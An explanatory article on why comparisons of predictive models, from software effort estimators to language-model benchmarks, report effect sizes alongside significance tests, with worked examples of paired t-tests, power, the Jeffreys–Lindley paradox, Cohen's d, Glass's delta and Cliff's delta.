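# Effect size and statistical significance in comparisons of predictive models

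## What does a significance test show when two predictive models are compared?

A predictive model is any procedure that uses information about a case to estimate something unknown about it, such as the hours a software project will take or whether a blood cell carries malaria parasites. It can be an equation, a neural network or an experienced person. Researchers usually judge which of two models is better by running both on cases whose true values they already know and comparing the errors. A significance test addresses whether chance alone could have produced the gap between them. Statisticians call the size of the gap an effect size, and papers that compare models often leave it out.

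Much of the debate about this omission comes from software engineering, where researchers often predict effort, meaning the hours of labour a project needs. Their studies disagree sharply. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen) found fifteen studies that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. Other researchers have compared regression, which fits an equation to past projects, with analogy, which reuses the known effort of the most similar past projects. *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (Shepperd, 2025) cites a review Shepperd co-wrote, in which seven of 20 studies favoured regression, nine favoured analogy and four favoured neither. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012)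 adds seven studies on whether a company can use other companies' records to make its predictions. Four found that the company's own records work better, and three found no significant difference.

Studies of the same question can rank the same models differently, which researchers call conclusion instability. It also occurs in software defect prediction. Shepperd's *How Do I Know Whether to Trust a Research Result?* cites an experiment on 622 pairs of projects in which a defect predictor built on one project worked on the other in only 4% of the pairs.

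The tallies are rougher than they look. Most of the fifteen studies behind the five-five-five split reported no significance test, as Jørgensen points out, so "no difference" is mostly his reading of the results. Some studies were tiny (in one, 14 project leaders estimated a single finished project). Two of the fifteen did not measure the accuracy of effort estimates; one looked at an input to the estimates, and the other at how well people foresaw maintenance problems. In a later review, *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007), Jørgensen found that experts were more accurate on average in ten of sixteen studies, a less even split. Analogy does far better in another review that Shepperd tabulates, by 36 results to 4, but that review counted every pairing of a study with a data set separately, so one study with many data sets could count as much as several small ones.

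Part of the disagreement, then, comes from how results are counted. Some of it remains, and someone choosing a model still doesn't know which to use. It helps to look at what a single study has established when it reports a winner or a tie.

### Errors, cases and pairs

Here is an invented example in which models A and B each predict the hours for four projects.

| Project | True hours | A predicts | B predicts | A's error | B's error | B's error minus A's |
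|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 460 | 330 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 720 | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| 4 | 250 | 220 | 205 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Mean | | | | 100 | 102.5 | 2.5 |

The residual for a case is the true value minus the predicted value, so A's residual is +10 hours on project 1 and −60 on project 2. The error columns give the residuals without their signs. The average of each column is the model's mean absolute residual, which is 100 hours for A and 102.5 for B, so A is more accurate by 2.5 hours on this measure.

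How much the errors vary also matters. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. It is about 135 hours for A's errors and about 120 for B's, mostly because both models do badly on project 3. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of only about 16 hours, because subtracting one model's error from the other's removes most of the effect of a project being hard for both.

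This is a paired comparison, in which both models predict the same cases and the researcher takes the difference between their errors on each case. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, explains the benefit of pairing by treating each error as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the case and noise. Subtracting one model's error from the other's on the same case cancels the average and the effect of the case. Medical researchers mostly cannot do this, because a patient who has taken drug A is no longer a fair test of drug B.

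The models are meant to predict the hours of future projects, since the hours of these four are already known. So researchers treat the test cases as a sample from some population, and the measured gap as an estimate of the gap in that population. They also keep the test cases out of the training data, because a model tested on cases it was trained on looks more accurate than it is. If data are scarce, they use cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts, hold out one part at a time for testing and train on the rest. Shepperd and a colleague did this in 1997 with 275 projects in nine data sets, holding out a single project each time.

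Real studies do not fit the assumptions of a significance test well, for two reasons. First, their data sets are not random samples of any population. Shepperd and MacDonell complain that researchers tend not to state which population they have in mind, such as all software projects or only large ones. Jørgensen left significance levels out of his review partly because none of the fifteen studies had defined a population or drawn from one at random. Second, the standard formulas assume independent results, but the results from the different parts of a cross-validation are not independent because the training sets overlap. Williams notes that this complicates the statistics.

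### What the p-value is, and what it is not

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which in a comparison of two models is normally that they have the same average error in the population. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. Researchers choose a threshold in advance, nearly always 0.05, and call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below it. Someone who tests many pairs of equally good models at the 0.05 threshold will wrongly find a difference about one time in twenty.

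The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. The power of a study is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Planners often aim for 80% power. Power depends on the size of the difference, so the same test set may give 95% power for a gap of 10 hours and 8% for a gap of one.

A significance test gives the probability of data like those observed, given the hypothesis that the models do not differ. Shepperd writes this as P(D | H) and distinguishes it from P(H | D), the probability of the hypothesis given the data, which is what people want to know. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean there is a 3% chance that the models do not differ, and Williams reprints the American Statistical Association's warning against reading it that way. Getting from P(D | H) to P(H | D) requires some idea of how plausible the hypothesis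 was beforehand. In his column for practitioners, Shepperd imagines announcing a working anti-gravity machine with p = 0.049, which nobody should believe because such machines were so unlikely to begin with.

The same arithmetic applies to more plausible claims. Suppose researchers test 1,000 modifications of a model, of which 100 help and 900 do nothing. At a threshold of 0.05, about 45 of the useless ones will come out significant. If the tests have 50% power, about 50 of the helpful ones will too. Nearly half of the significant results (45 of 95) are then false alarms.

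A small p-value also does not explain where a difference comes from. Williams compared classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes, on whether they could tell from video and sensor data if a given mouse in a cage was observable. He scored them on the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Logistic regression beat a support vector machine with p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but the outputs of support vector machines are known to be poor as probabilities. After he rescaled the outputs of all the classifiers with a standard correction, he could no longer tell from the data whether these two differed in any way that mattered.

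### How the number of cases gets into the result

For errors measured on a scale, such as hours, the standard choice is the paired t-test. The researcher takes the differences for the n cases and works out

t = √n × (mean difference / standard deviation of the differences).

The reasoning behind it is short. If the differences are independent and have a standard deviation of s, then their mean varies from one sample of n cases to the next with a standard deviation of s/√n. Dividing the observed mean by s/√n gives the number of such units by which it lies away from zero. With a large sample, a t beyond about 2 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05. For the four projects above, t is √4 × 2.5/16, or about 0.3. (If the errors had come from two separate groups of four projects, the corresponding figure would have been 0.03, which shows how much pairing helps.)

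The fraction in t compares the gap with the spread of the differences. It is one kind of standardised effect size, and it depends on the models and the population. The other factor, √n, depends on the number of cases collected. A reader who has only the p-value cannot tell whether it is small because the effect is large or because there are many cases. In the next table, the standard deviation of the differences is always 20 hours.

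| Mean gap | Cases | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 hour | 1,600 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 5.0 | below 0.000001 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 1.6 | 0.15 |

The first three rows describe the same one-hour advantage, but the test result goes from unremarkable to overwhelming with no change in either model. In the last row, the advantage is ten hours, and it is not significant. If one research group published the third row and another published the fourth, and both reported only significance, a reviewer would record a clear win for the one-hour improvement and "no difference" for the ten-hour one.

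With enough cases, almost any gap that is not exactly zero becomes significant. If the spread is 20 hours, a gap of one hour needs roughly 1,540 cases to be significant, and a gap of six minutes needs roughly 154,000. A sample of 154,000 would be large for software projects but not for test items for an image classifier.

Deciding what counts as a case can require care. The mouse videos gave Williams 20,343 test examples, one per mouse per second. They came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip, and consecutive seconds of one mouse are nearly identical, so he averaged within each combination and set n to 176. If he had used 20,343 in the formula, √n would have been almost eleven times as large, even though the additional examples contained little extra information. Repeating a cross-validation on the same data and counting every repetition as new evidence inflates n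 in the same way.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A p-value above the threshold can mean that the models hardly differ, or that they do differ but the study was too small to show it. Power helps indicate which is more likely. If the true gap is 10 hours and the spread is 20 hours, a study with ten cases will detect the gap about 29% of the time. With the same spread, a study with 100 cases will detect a true gap of one hour only about 8% of the time, and would need about 3,100 cases to reach 80%. The study with 100 cases was therefore very likely to give a non-significant result, whether or not the one-hour gap was real.

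Even researchers who understand significance tests sometimes misread a large p-value. In a paper that urges researchers to report effect sizes, Shepperd and MacDonell re-examined an old comparison of regression and analogy on a data set called Telecom1. The mean absolute residual was 124.7 for regression and 136.0 for analogy, and a test of the difference gave p = 0.714, which they described as "making it highly likely that there is no difference". The p-value doesn't support that conclusion. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference, and a small study of two models that really do differ can easily produce a p-value this large. Shepperd and MacDonell go on to say, correctly, that one cannot reliably tell the two techniques apart. They also used the Mann–Whitney test, which is designed for separate groups. Both techniques had predicted the same projects,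 so a paired test would have had a better chance of finding a difference.

In the mouse data, the difference between logistic regression and a small neural network was not significant (t = 0.87, p = 0.38), but this does not show that the models were equivalent. Williams also did a Bayesian analysis, which unlike the test gives probabilities for the size of the gap. He treated any gap smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences as no difference in practice. The probability that the models were equivalent in this sense was 66%, with a 33% probability that logistic regression was better by more than that and about 1% that it was worse. None of these reached his standard of 95%, so the analysis did not settle whether the models were equivalent.

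Many benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, so the difference between two models on one item can only be 1, 0 or −1. Researchers usually compare such scores with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, since the rest do not help to separate the two. Williams applies it to an experiment on sentences that mix two languages, where a graph neural network and a large language model had to pick out the naturally occurring sentence from a pair. For Danish and English, the network alone was right on 198 of 1,000 items and the language model alone on 159. The test statistic is (|159 − 198| − 1)² / (159 + 198), about 4.0, and p = 0.045, so the network's lead is only just significant at the 0.05 level.

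That experiment included ten other language pairs. The language model did clearly better for Turkish and English (p = 0.00067), and the p-value was above 0.05 for the remaining nine. If these had been eleven separate papers, a reviewer would have counted one for the network, one for the language model and nine with no difference. This is conclusion instability within a single experiment on the same two models. Some of it may be real, because the models may well suit different languages. But if the models were equally good, eleven independent tests would have a 43% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, so the narrow result for Danish deserves little weight.

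For scores of this kind, researchers can calculate in advance what gap a benchmark can detect. If d is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right and n is the number of items, the smallest gap that a study will detect 80% of the time, at a significance threshold of 0.05, is roughly 2.8 × √(d/n). With 200 questions and d = 5%, this is 4.4 percentage points. Studies do find smaller gaps, but less reliably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, uses this calculation to judge claims in its field. It concludes that, for methods that select which video frames a model sees, "no significant difference" on 200 questions establishes very little.

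*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, applies the same reasoning to its own leaderboard. It uses a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. Any two of the five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the 322 test items on average, so the benchmark can detect gaps of about 3.6 points or more between them. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. *PolyRoute* gives no rankings by language, which is sensible because each language has only about 26 items. Two systems that disagree on a quarter of those items would have to be 34 points apart for the benchmark to distinguish them.

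### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley pointed out that, with a large sample, a result can be significant even when the same data make the null hypothesis very probably true. Calculating the probability of the null hypothesis requires Bayes' theorem and a prior probability, which is how likely the hypothesis was before the data were seen.

Suppose that the prior probability of a true gap of exactly zero is 50%, and that the other 50% is spread evenly over all gaps from −20 to +20 hours. The standard deviation of the differences is again 20 hours. Write c for the prior probability of the null hypothesis, s for the standard deviation, I for the width of the range of possible gaps (here 40 hours) and z for the distance of the result from zero in units of s/√n. The probability of the null hypothesis after the data is then very nearly

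c·e^(−z²/2) / [c·e^(−z²/2) + (1 − c)·(s/I)·√(2π/n)].

A result that just reaches p = 0.05 has z = 1.96, whatever the number of cases. As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the fraction approaches 1.

| Cases | Observed gap at p = 0.05 | Probability that the true gap is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 hours | 54% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 hour | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 hours | 92% |
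| 1,000,000 | 0.04 hours | 99% |

The middle column shows that with 10,000 cases, a result at p = 0.05 corresponds to an observed gap of about 24 minutes. That is somewhat larger than we would expect from two equal models. But a gap of only 24 minutes would be even less likely if the true difference could be anything up to 20 hours in either direction. No difference is therefore the better explanation of the two, even though the test rejects it.

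A simulation shows the same effect in studies that compare classifiers over many data sets. It trains four random forests (each a vote among ten decision trees) on artificial data and compares them with the Friedman test, which ranks the models on every data set. In one version, all four are equally good. The other version flips 30 of the 1,000 test predictions from each of three forests on every data set, which leaves the fourth better by at most three percentage points. The simulation runs each version 1,000 times and counts the p-values between 0.003 and 0.03, which most readers would take as good evidence of a difference.

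When the forests are equally good, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 27 of the 1,000 land in that range however many data sets there are. When one forest is better and there are 12 data sets, 402 land there, so a p-value of 0.01 is strong evidence of a difference. With 50 data sets, only 3 land there, because the real difference makes nearly all the p-values much smaller, with an average of about 0.00002. A p-value of 0.01 then favors the conclusion that the forests are equally good, by about nine to one. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the forests do not differ is around 90%.

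Both demonstrations depend on their assumptions about what was likely beforehand. If nobody expected a gap of more than one hour in either direction, the 92% in the table drops to 37%. The lump of probability on exactly zero matters even more than the range of possible gaps, because without it there is no paradox. The simulation could make four forests equally good by construction, but two methods that work differently will hardly ever have exactly the same average error. Williams quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues as saying that they rarely believe a null hypothesis can be strictly true.

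That objection is a good one, but it does little to make the significant result more useful. Even if we rule out a gap of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval around the gap found with 10,000 cases runs from about zero to 0.8 hours. A true gap of half an hour would matter little more than no gap to someone choosing a model to plan projects of several hundred hours.

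## How do Cohen's d and related measures express the size of a difference?

The simplest measure of effect size is the difference itself, in its original units. For example, one model's errors may average 20 hours less than another's, or one language model's accuracy may be five percentage points higher than another's. A project manager can weigh 20 hours against the cost of changing models. Kampenes, Dybå and colleagues (2007) point out in *Systematic Review of Effect Size in Software Engineering Experiments* that a difference of eight hours is a better basis for judging practical importance than a standardised difference of 0.5.

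Natural units are harder to use across studies. Twenty hours is a large improvement on a data set where errors rarely exceed 50 hours, but hardly noticeable where they run into thousands. Some studies don't measure errors in hours. Reviewers who want to average the results of many studies (meta-analysis) need a common scale. They get one by dividing each difference by a standard deviation in the same units, so the units cancel. Researchers also need this ratio to calculate power when they plan a study.

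Dividing by the standard deviation can make equal differences look unequal. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, gives the example of two studies that both find a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation is 2 in the first study and 1 in the second, so the standardised effects are 0.25 and 0.5. Someone who saw only those two figures might think the effect was twice as large in the second study, when only the spread differed. According to the chapter, there are good reasons to prefer natural units wherever possible.

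### Three ways to standardise

Suppose a new model A competes with a baseline B. Write M for a model's mean error, s for the standard deviation of its errors and n for the number of cases. Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is

d = (M_B − M_A) / s_p, where s_p = √{[(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)}.

Here s_p is the pooled standard deviation. If the two models have the same number of cases, s_p squared is the average of their squared standard deviations. With the subtraction in this order, a positive d means that the new model has the smaller errors.

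Glass's delta divides by the baseline's standard deviation alone:

Δ = (M_B − M_A) / s_B.

Hedges' g corrects a bias in d, which tends to come out slightly too large in small samples. With N errors in total,

g = d × [1 − 3/(4N − 9)].

The correction reduces d by about 10% when N is 10 and about 1% when N is 60, so it rarely matters outside very small studies. The names of these measures vary across the literature. Kampenes and colleagues use "Hedges' g" for the ratio before the correction, and "Cohen's d" for a version that divides by n where the formula above has n − 1. It therefore helps to check which formula each study used before comparing their figures.

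Here is a small invented example in which the new model is better on average but much more erratic.

| Model | Errors (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 15.8 |
| New model | 20, 50, 80, 110, 140 | 80 | 47.4 |

The gap is 20 hours and the pooled standard deviation is 35.4 hours, so d is 20/35.4, or 0.57, and g is 0.51. Glass's delta is 20/15.8, or 1.26, more than twice d. If the erratic model had been the baseline, delta's magnitude would have been only 0.42.

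A standard deviation of 35.4 hours describes neither model. Kampenes and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that if one standard deviation is more than four times the other, researchers should calculate the effect size with each and discuss why the results differ. That threshold seems too lenient, because the ratio in the example is only three and the two effect sizes are already 1.26 and 0.42.

Glass's delta is especially useful when researchers compare several new models with one baseline. For example, a model C might have errors that average 85 hours with a standard deviation of 15.8. C reduces the baseline's average error by 15 hours and A reduces it by 20, but C has the larger d (0.95 against 0.57) because its errors vary less. Delta divides both reductions by the baseline's standard deviation, which gives 0.95 for C and 1.26 for A and so ranks the models by how many hours they remove.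 However, delta is less precise because it takes its standard deviation from only one of the two samples, and it makes every improvement look small when the baseline's errors vary widely.

Both measures treat the errors as two separate groups. In a paired comparison, one can instead divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences, which is often much smaller and so gives a larger effect size. Cliff's delta uses no standard deviation and is based on counting how often one model's errors exceed the other's.

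### How precisely a study measures d

A d calculated from a sample is an estimate, and another sample would give a different one. For two separate groups, the standard error of d (roughly, how far it typically varies from sample to sample) is approximately

SE = √[(n_A + n_B)/(n_A × n_B) + d²/(2(n_A + n_B))].

The first term reflects the uncertainty in the two means, and the second reflects the uncertainty in the standard deviation. The first term is much larger unless d is very large. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The next table applies this to an observed d of 0.5.

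| Cases per model | 95% confidence interval for d |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.39 to 1.39 |
| 30 | −0.01 to 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 800 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

With 30 cases per model, the data are compatible both with no difference and with one twice as large as the estimate. A significance test is no more informative at this sample size. A study with 30 people per group has a 0.47 probability of finding a true effect of 0.5 significant (Cohen, 1990).

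Two years later, in *A Power Primer*, Cohen listed the sample sizes needed for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold: 26 per group for a d of 0.8, 64 for 0.5 and 393 for 0.2. Samples of these sizes still give imprecise estimates of the effect. With 64 cases per model, an observed d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.85.

The formula for the standard error assumes errors that are roughly normal and equally spread in both groups, but the errors of predictive models often are neither. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the bootstrap as the default for experiments in computing. The computer draws cases at random from the study's data, putting each one back, until it has a new sample of the original size. It then recalculates the statistic, such as d, and repeats the procedure, typically 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles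 of the results are the ends of the interval.

When both models have predicted the same cases, each bootstrap draw has to keep a case's two errors together. The draws also have to be of independent units, which for Williams's mouse videos would mean whole clips rather than single seconds. Krishnamachari warns that with fewer than about eight units, the bootstrap intervals come out too narrow.

Readers can often calculate d when a published study doesn't report it. If the study compared two separate groups with a t-test, then d = t × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B). This formula does not work for a paired t-test, whose t is usually larger for the same difference. *Effect Sizes* discusses an experiment in which Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts. With about 310,000 users, the test gave t = −5.63, which is far past the usual threshold for significance. Assuming two groups of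 equal size, the formula gives a d of 0.02 (ignoring the sign). In natural units, the share of positive words in those users' own posts fell by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Many papers describe a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen proposed these labels and explains in *A Power Primer* how he chose them. He intended a medium effect to be "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". He set a small effect noticeably below medium but not so low as to be trivial, and a large effect the same distance above medium. He says he made these definitions subjectively, and they have not changed since 1977.

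On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, a medium difference (d = 0.5) is 7.5 points. The difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls is about 0.2 standard deviations, and between 14- and 18-year-old girls about 0.5. Dutch men are on average about 13 centimetres taller than Dutch women, a d of roughly 2, but a randomly chosen woman is still taller than a randomly chosen man about 8% of the time.

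Cohen meant the labels for planning studies, when a researcher has to assume an effect size to decide how many people to recruit and may have no earlier study to take it from. Kampenes and colleagues note that in his later papers he recommended reporting an effect size with a confidence interval, and did not recommend using the three categories to judge observed effects. Researchers still use them that way. Among the experiments that Kampenes and colleagues reviewed, one author treated effects of at least 0.6 as practically significant, citing Cohen, and two others used a threshold of 0.5.

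Cohen's labels fit predictive models badly. Suppose one language model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and another answers 75%. If each answer is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.43, so d is about 0.12. This is below 0.2, Cohen's value for a small effect, which a model at 75% would have to gain about eight points to reach. Yet the better model makes a fifth fewer mistakes, which could be worth a lot to a company that runs it on a million queries a day.

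*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* makes a similar complaint about psychology, where it counts judging effects by arbitrary standards among the most common mistakes. It proposes comparing an effect with well-understood benchmarks or working out its concrete consequences. It argues that a correlation of 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2, is small for any single event but may be consequential over many events.

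### What software engineering experiments found and reported

An alternative to Cohen's labels is to compare an effect with those usually found in the same field. Kampenes and colleagues reviewed 92 controlled experiments in software engineering published between 1993 and 2002. They calculated 284 standardised effect sizes from the 64 experiments that were reported in enough detail. The median was 0.60 and the mean 0.81. They divided the estimates into thirds by size and used the median of each third as the field's own benchmark for small, medium and large effects.

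| | Cohen | Software engineering experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Large | 0.8 | 1.40 |

An effect of 0.8, large by Cohen's standard, is nothing special here, since about 40% of the estimates exceed it.

There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to predictive models. First, the experiments had people or teams carry out software tasks with different methods or tools, and people's performance may not vary the way models' errors do. Second, the estimates probably overstate the true effects, because Kampenes and colleagues ignored the sign of each estimate, so chance variation in either direction counted as an effect. With 15 people per group and no true difference, half of all studies would still produce an estimate larger than about 0.25. The figures are therefore a better guide to which observed values are common in that literature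 than to the size of the underlying effects.

Only 27 of the 92 experiments (29%) reported an effect size for at least one of their main tests, leaving readers of the others to calculate it themselves. Of the 27, 17 gave it only in natural units or percentages, eight gave only a standardised measure and two gave both. Papers gave an effect size in natural units or percentages for 17.9% of the significant tests but only 3.7% of the non-significant ones, even though non-significant results are the hardest to interpret without one.

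*Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (de Oliveira Neto, Torkar and colleagues, 2017) is a later survey that covers far more papers in less detail. It used a program to search 5,196 papers, published in five leading journals between 2001 and 2015, for the names of statistical methods. The program found statistical tests in 1,380 papers and effect size measures in 513, and the use of effect size measures rose over the period.

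The figure of 513 is hard to compare with the earlier 29%. The most common measures it counted were Pearson's correlation (184 papers) and Spearman's (104), which researchers often calculate for reasons unrelated to how much better one method is than another. Cliff's delta appeared in 63 papers. The program would probably also have missed a paper that only stated a difference in hours or as a percentage, whereas 19 of the 27 experiments that reported an effect size in the earlier review gave one in natural units or percentages. Confidence intervals were rarer than effect sizes, appearing in 369 papers.

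de Oliveira Neto and colleagues doubt that a standardised figure persuades anyone outside research. They contrast "significantly better than Y, with an effect size of 0.6" with a statement that training one employee takes two hours and the new algorithm then saves six hours of manual work on every case. A manager can act on the second.

In recent guidance, Krishnamachari likewise asks authors to report the absolute effect first, in natural units (such as a delay shortened by 70 milliseconds), then the relative effect (62%), a confidence interval for the difference (45 to 95 milliseconds), the conditions under which the result holds and, last, the significance test. Cohen's d is a useful supplement, mainly for comparing studies that use different units, but its labels are rough guides and do not replace knowledge of the field.

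*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes an open-source tool for testing language models that reports Cohen's d and Hedges' g next to its p-values, along with bootstrap confidence intervals for each model's scores. For right-or-wrong answers it offers the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. For the models at 80% and 75%, the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the ratio is 1.33. The tool's results could mislead users when two models have answered the same questions, because its paired t-test uses the spread of the differences, while its d divides by the pooled spread of the scores. A gap can therefore have a very small p-value and a very small d even on a modest number of questions, if the two models tend to score low on the same questions.

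## What does Cliff's delta measure, and when does it disagree with Cohen's d?

Cohen's d and Glass's delta are both based on the difference between two means, and a few very large values can dominate a mean. Predictive models often produce such errors. An effort model may be within ten hours on most projects but off by hundreds of hours on one. The errors are then skewed, and their mean is well above the typical error. The mean also varies a lot between samples, depending on how many of the rare large errors each sample contains. The standard deviation is even more sensitive to large errors because it squares each value's distance from the mean.

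Krishnamachari gives an extreme example, a simulated queue of computing jobs in which most jobs are short and a few are enormous. Without a cap on job size, the average time to finish a job under first-come, first-served scheduling would be infinite, so the measured average would never settle, however long the simulation ran. Krishnamachari caps the sizes and recommends reporting the median and high percentiles of skewed data alongside the mean.

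### Counting pairs

Cliff's delta, named after the psychologist Norman Cliff, uses only the order of the errors. The researcher pairs every error of model A with every error of model B and notes which of the two is larger. With n_A errors from one model and n_B from the other,

δ = (pairs in which B's error is larger − pairs in which A's error is larger) / (n_A × n_B).

With the subtraction in this order, a positive δ favours A. The value is 1 if every error of A is smaller than every error of B, −1 if every error of A is larger than every error of B, and 0 if each model has the smaller error in the same number of pairs.

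Cliff's delta (δ) counts tied pairs only in its denominator. *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure* (Meissel and Yao, 2024) compares the test scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 with the later scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Of the 30 pairs, the later score is higher in 17, lower in 5 and equal in 8, so δ is (17 − 5)/30, or 0.40. Coarse scales produce many ties, which pull δ towards zero.

The Mann–Whitney test, which Shepperd and MacDonell used on the Telecom1 data, relies on the same count. Its statistic U is the number of pairs that one model wins, with each tie counting as half. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error of A is smaller than a randomly chosen error of B (again counting half of any ties). András Vargha and Harold Delaney proposed this measure in 2000 under the name A. If both measures point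 towards the same model,

probability of superiority = (1 + δ)/2.

For the test scores, that is (17 + 4)/30, or 0.70. Some software reports δ under a third name, the rank-biserial correlation.

### An example in which the two measures disagree

Suppose model A has errors of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 40 hours, and model B has errors of 4, 6, 7, 10 and 12 hours. Pairing each of A's errors with each of B's gives 25 pairs.

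| A's error | B's errors that are larger | B's errors that are smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 9 |

A has the smaller error in 16 of the 25 pairs and the larger in 9, so δ is 7/25, or 0.28 in A's favour. The probability of superiority is 16/25, or 0.64. But A's mean error is 11.8 hours and B's is 7.8. Their standard deviations are 16.0 and 3.2 hours, and the pooled standard deviation is 11.5, so d is 4/11.5, or about 0.35 in B's favour.

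A's 40-hour error causes the disagreement. The next table changes that one error and leaves the other nine alone.

| A's largest error | A's mean | Cohen's d | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 6.4 | 0.36 for A | 0.28 for A |
| 40 hours | 11.8 | 0.35 for B | 0.28 for A |
| 400 hours | 83.8 | 0.61 for B | 0.28 for A |

Delta stays the same because 13, 40 and 400 are all larger than every error of B. Cohen's d changes sign, but it responds only weakly to the last change, in which the gap between the means grows from 4 hours to 76. The huge error increases both the mean and the standard deviation, so d could not exceed about 0.63 in this example, however large that error became. Cohen's d also depends on the scale. If the researcher takes logarithms of the original errors, d becomes 0.14 in A's favour, while δ is still 0.28 because logarithms preserve order.

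The better model depends on how much errors cost. A company whose losses grow in proportion to the hours of error should choose B, which has the lower mean error. Over 100 projects with errors like these, A would be off by 1,180 hours in total and B by 780. The case for B is stronger if a 40-hour error could bankrupt the company.

A planner who can only use estimates within five hours should choose A, which provides three such estimates while B provides one. Delta favors the right model for this planner, because a miss of 40 hours is no worse than a miss of 10. More generally, delta suits users who care about how often a model is closer rather than how large its errors are when it fails. Some researchers would discard the 40 as an outlier, which is reasonable only if it is a recording mistake. If A really makes such errors, the company will have to deal with them, and it needs more test cases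 to find out how common they are.

Ten errors are too few to settle the matter for either user. The Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.55, and a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for δ from about −0.53 to 0.82.

Researchers can also bootstrap an interval for δ. Each resample should keep a case's two errors together, even though δ ignores the pairing. The bootstrap fails when δ is exactly 1 or −1, because every resample then gives the same value and the interval has zero width, even with only three cases per model.

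Studies that use δ still need enough data. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated audits that ask a language model the same question repeatedly and count the brands it recommends. With five repetitions, a study had only a 15–19% chance of detecting a large δ. It needed 15 to 25 repetitions to reach 80%.

Meissel (2010) complains in *A practical guide to using Cliff's Delta* that many researchers recognise that their data are not normal and switch to a rank-based test, but still report Cohen's d. This can confuse readers, because with errors like those above and many more cases, a paper could report a significant Mann–Whitney result in favour of A next to a d in favour of B.

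### Converting d to delta

When errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ for both models, d and δ carry the same information. Take one error at random from each model. The difference, B's error minus A's, is also normal. Its mean is the gap between the two means, which is d × σ, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of independent values add. The probability that this difference is above zero is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Delta is this probability minus the probability of the reverse, so

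δ = Φ(d/√2) − [1 − Φ(d/√2)] = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1.

The formula converts d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to δ values of 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. In *Cliff's Delta Calculator*, Macbeth, Razumiejczyk and Ledesma (2011) compared how well people thought they had done on a series of cognitive tasks with how well they had actually done. The scores were close to normal, and Cohen's d was 0.63. The formula predicts a δ of 0.34 for that d, and the observed value was 0.35 (ignoring the sign).

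That difference was statistically significant, which contradicts a remark in the same paper that a significant result should come with a δ near 1 or −1.

The formula can be badly wrong when errors are skewed. In the five-case example, it converts a d of 0.35 in B's favour to a δ of about 0.20 in B's favour, but the actual δ is 0.28 in A's favour. A reviewer who has only d from one study and only δ from another cannot safely convert between them without knowing how the errors are distributed.

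### Two sets of cut-offs

Many researchers label values of δ as negligible, small, medium or large, with boundaries at 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474. *Efficient Effect Size Computation* (Torchiano, 2020), the manual for an R package that labels each δ it calculates, credits these boundaries to a 2006 conference paper by Romano and colleagues on student surveys. Vargha and Delaney set boundaries for the probability of superiority at 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. Both sets are meant to correspond to Cohen's labels for d, but only Vargha and Delaney's match the formula.

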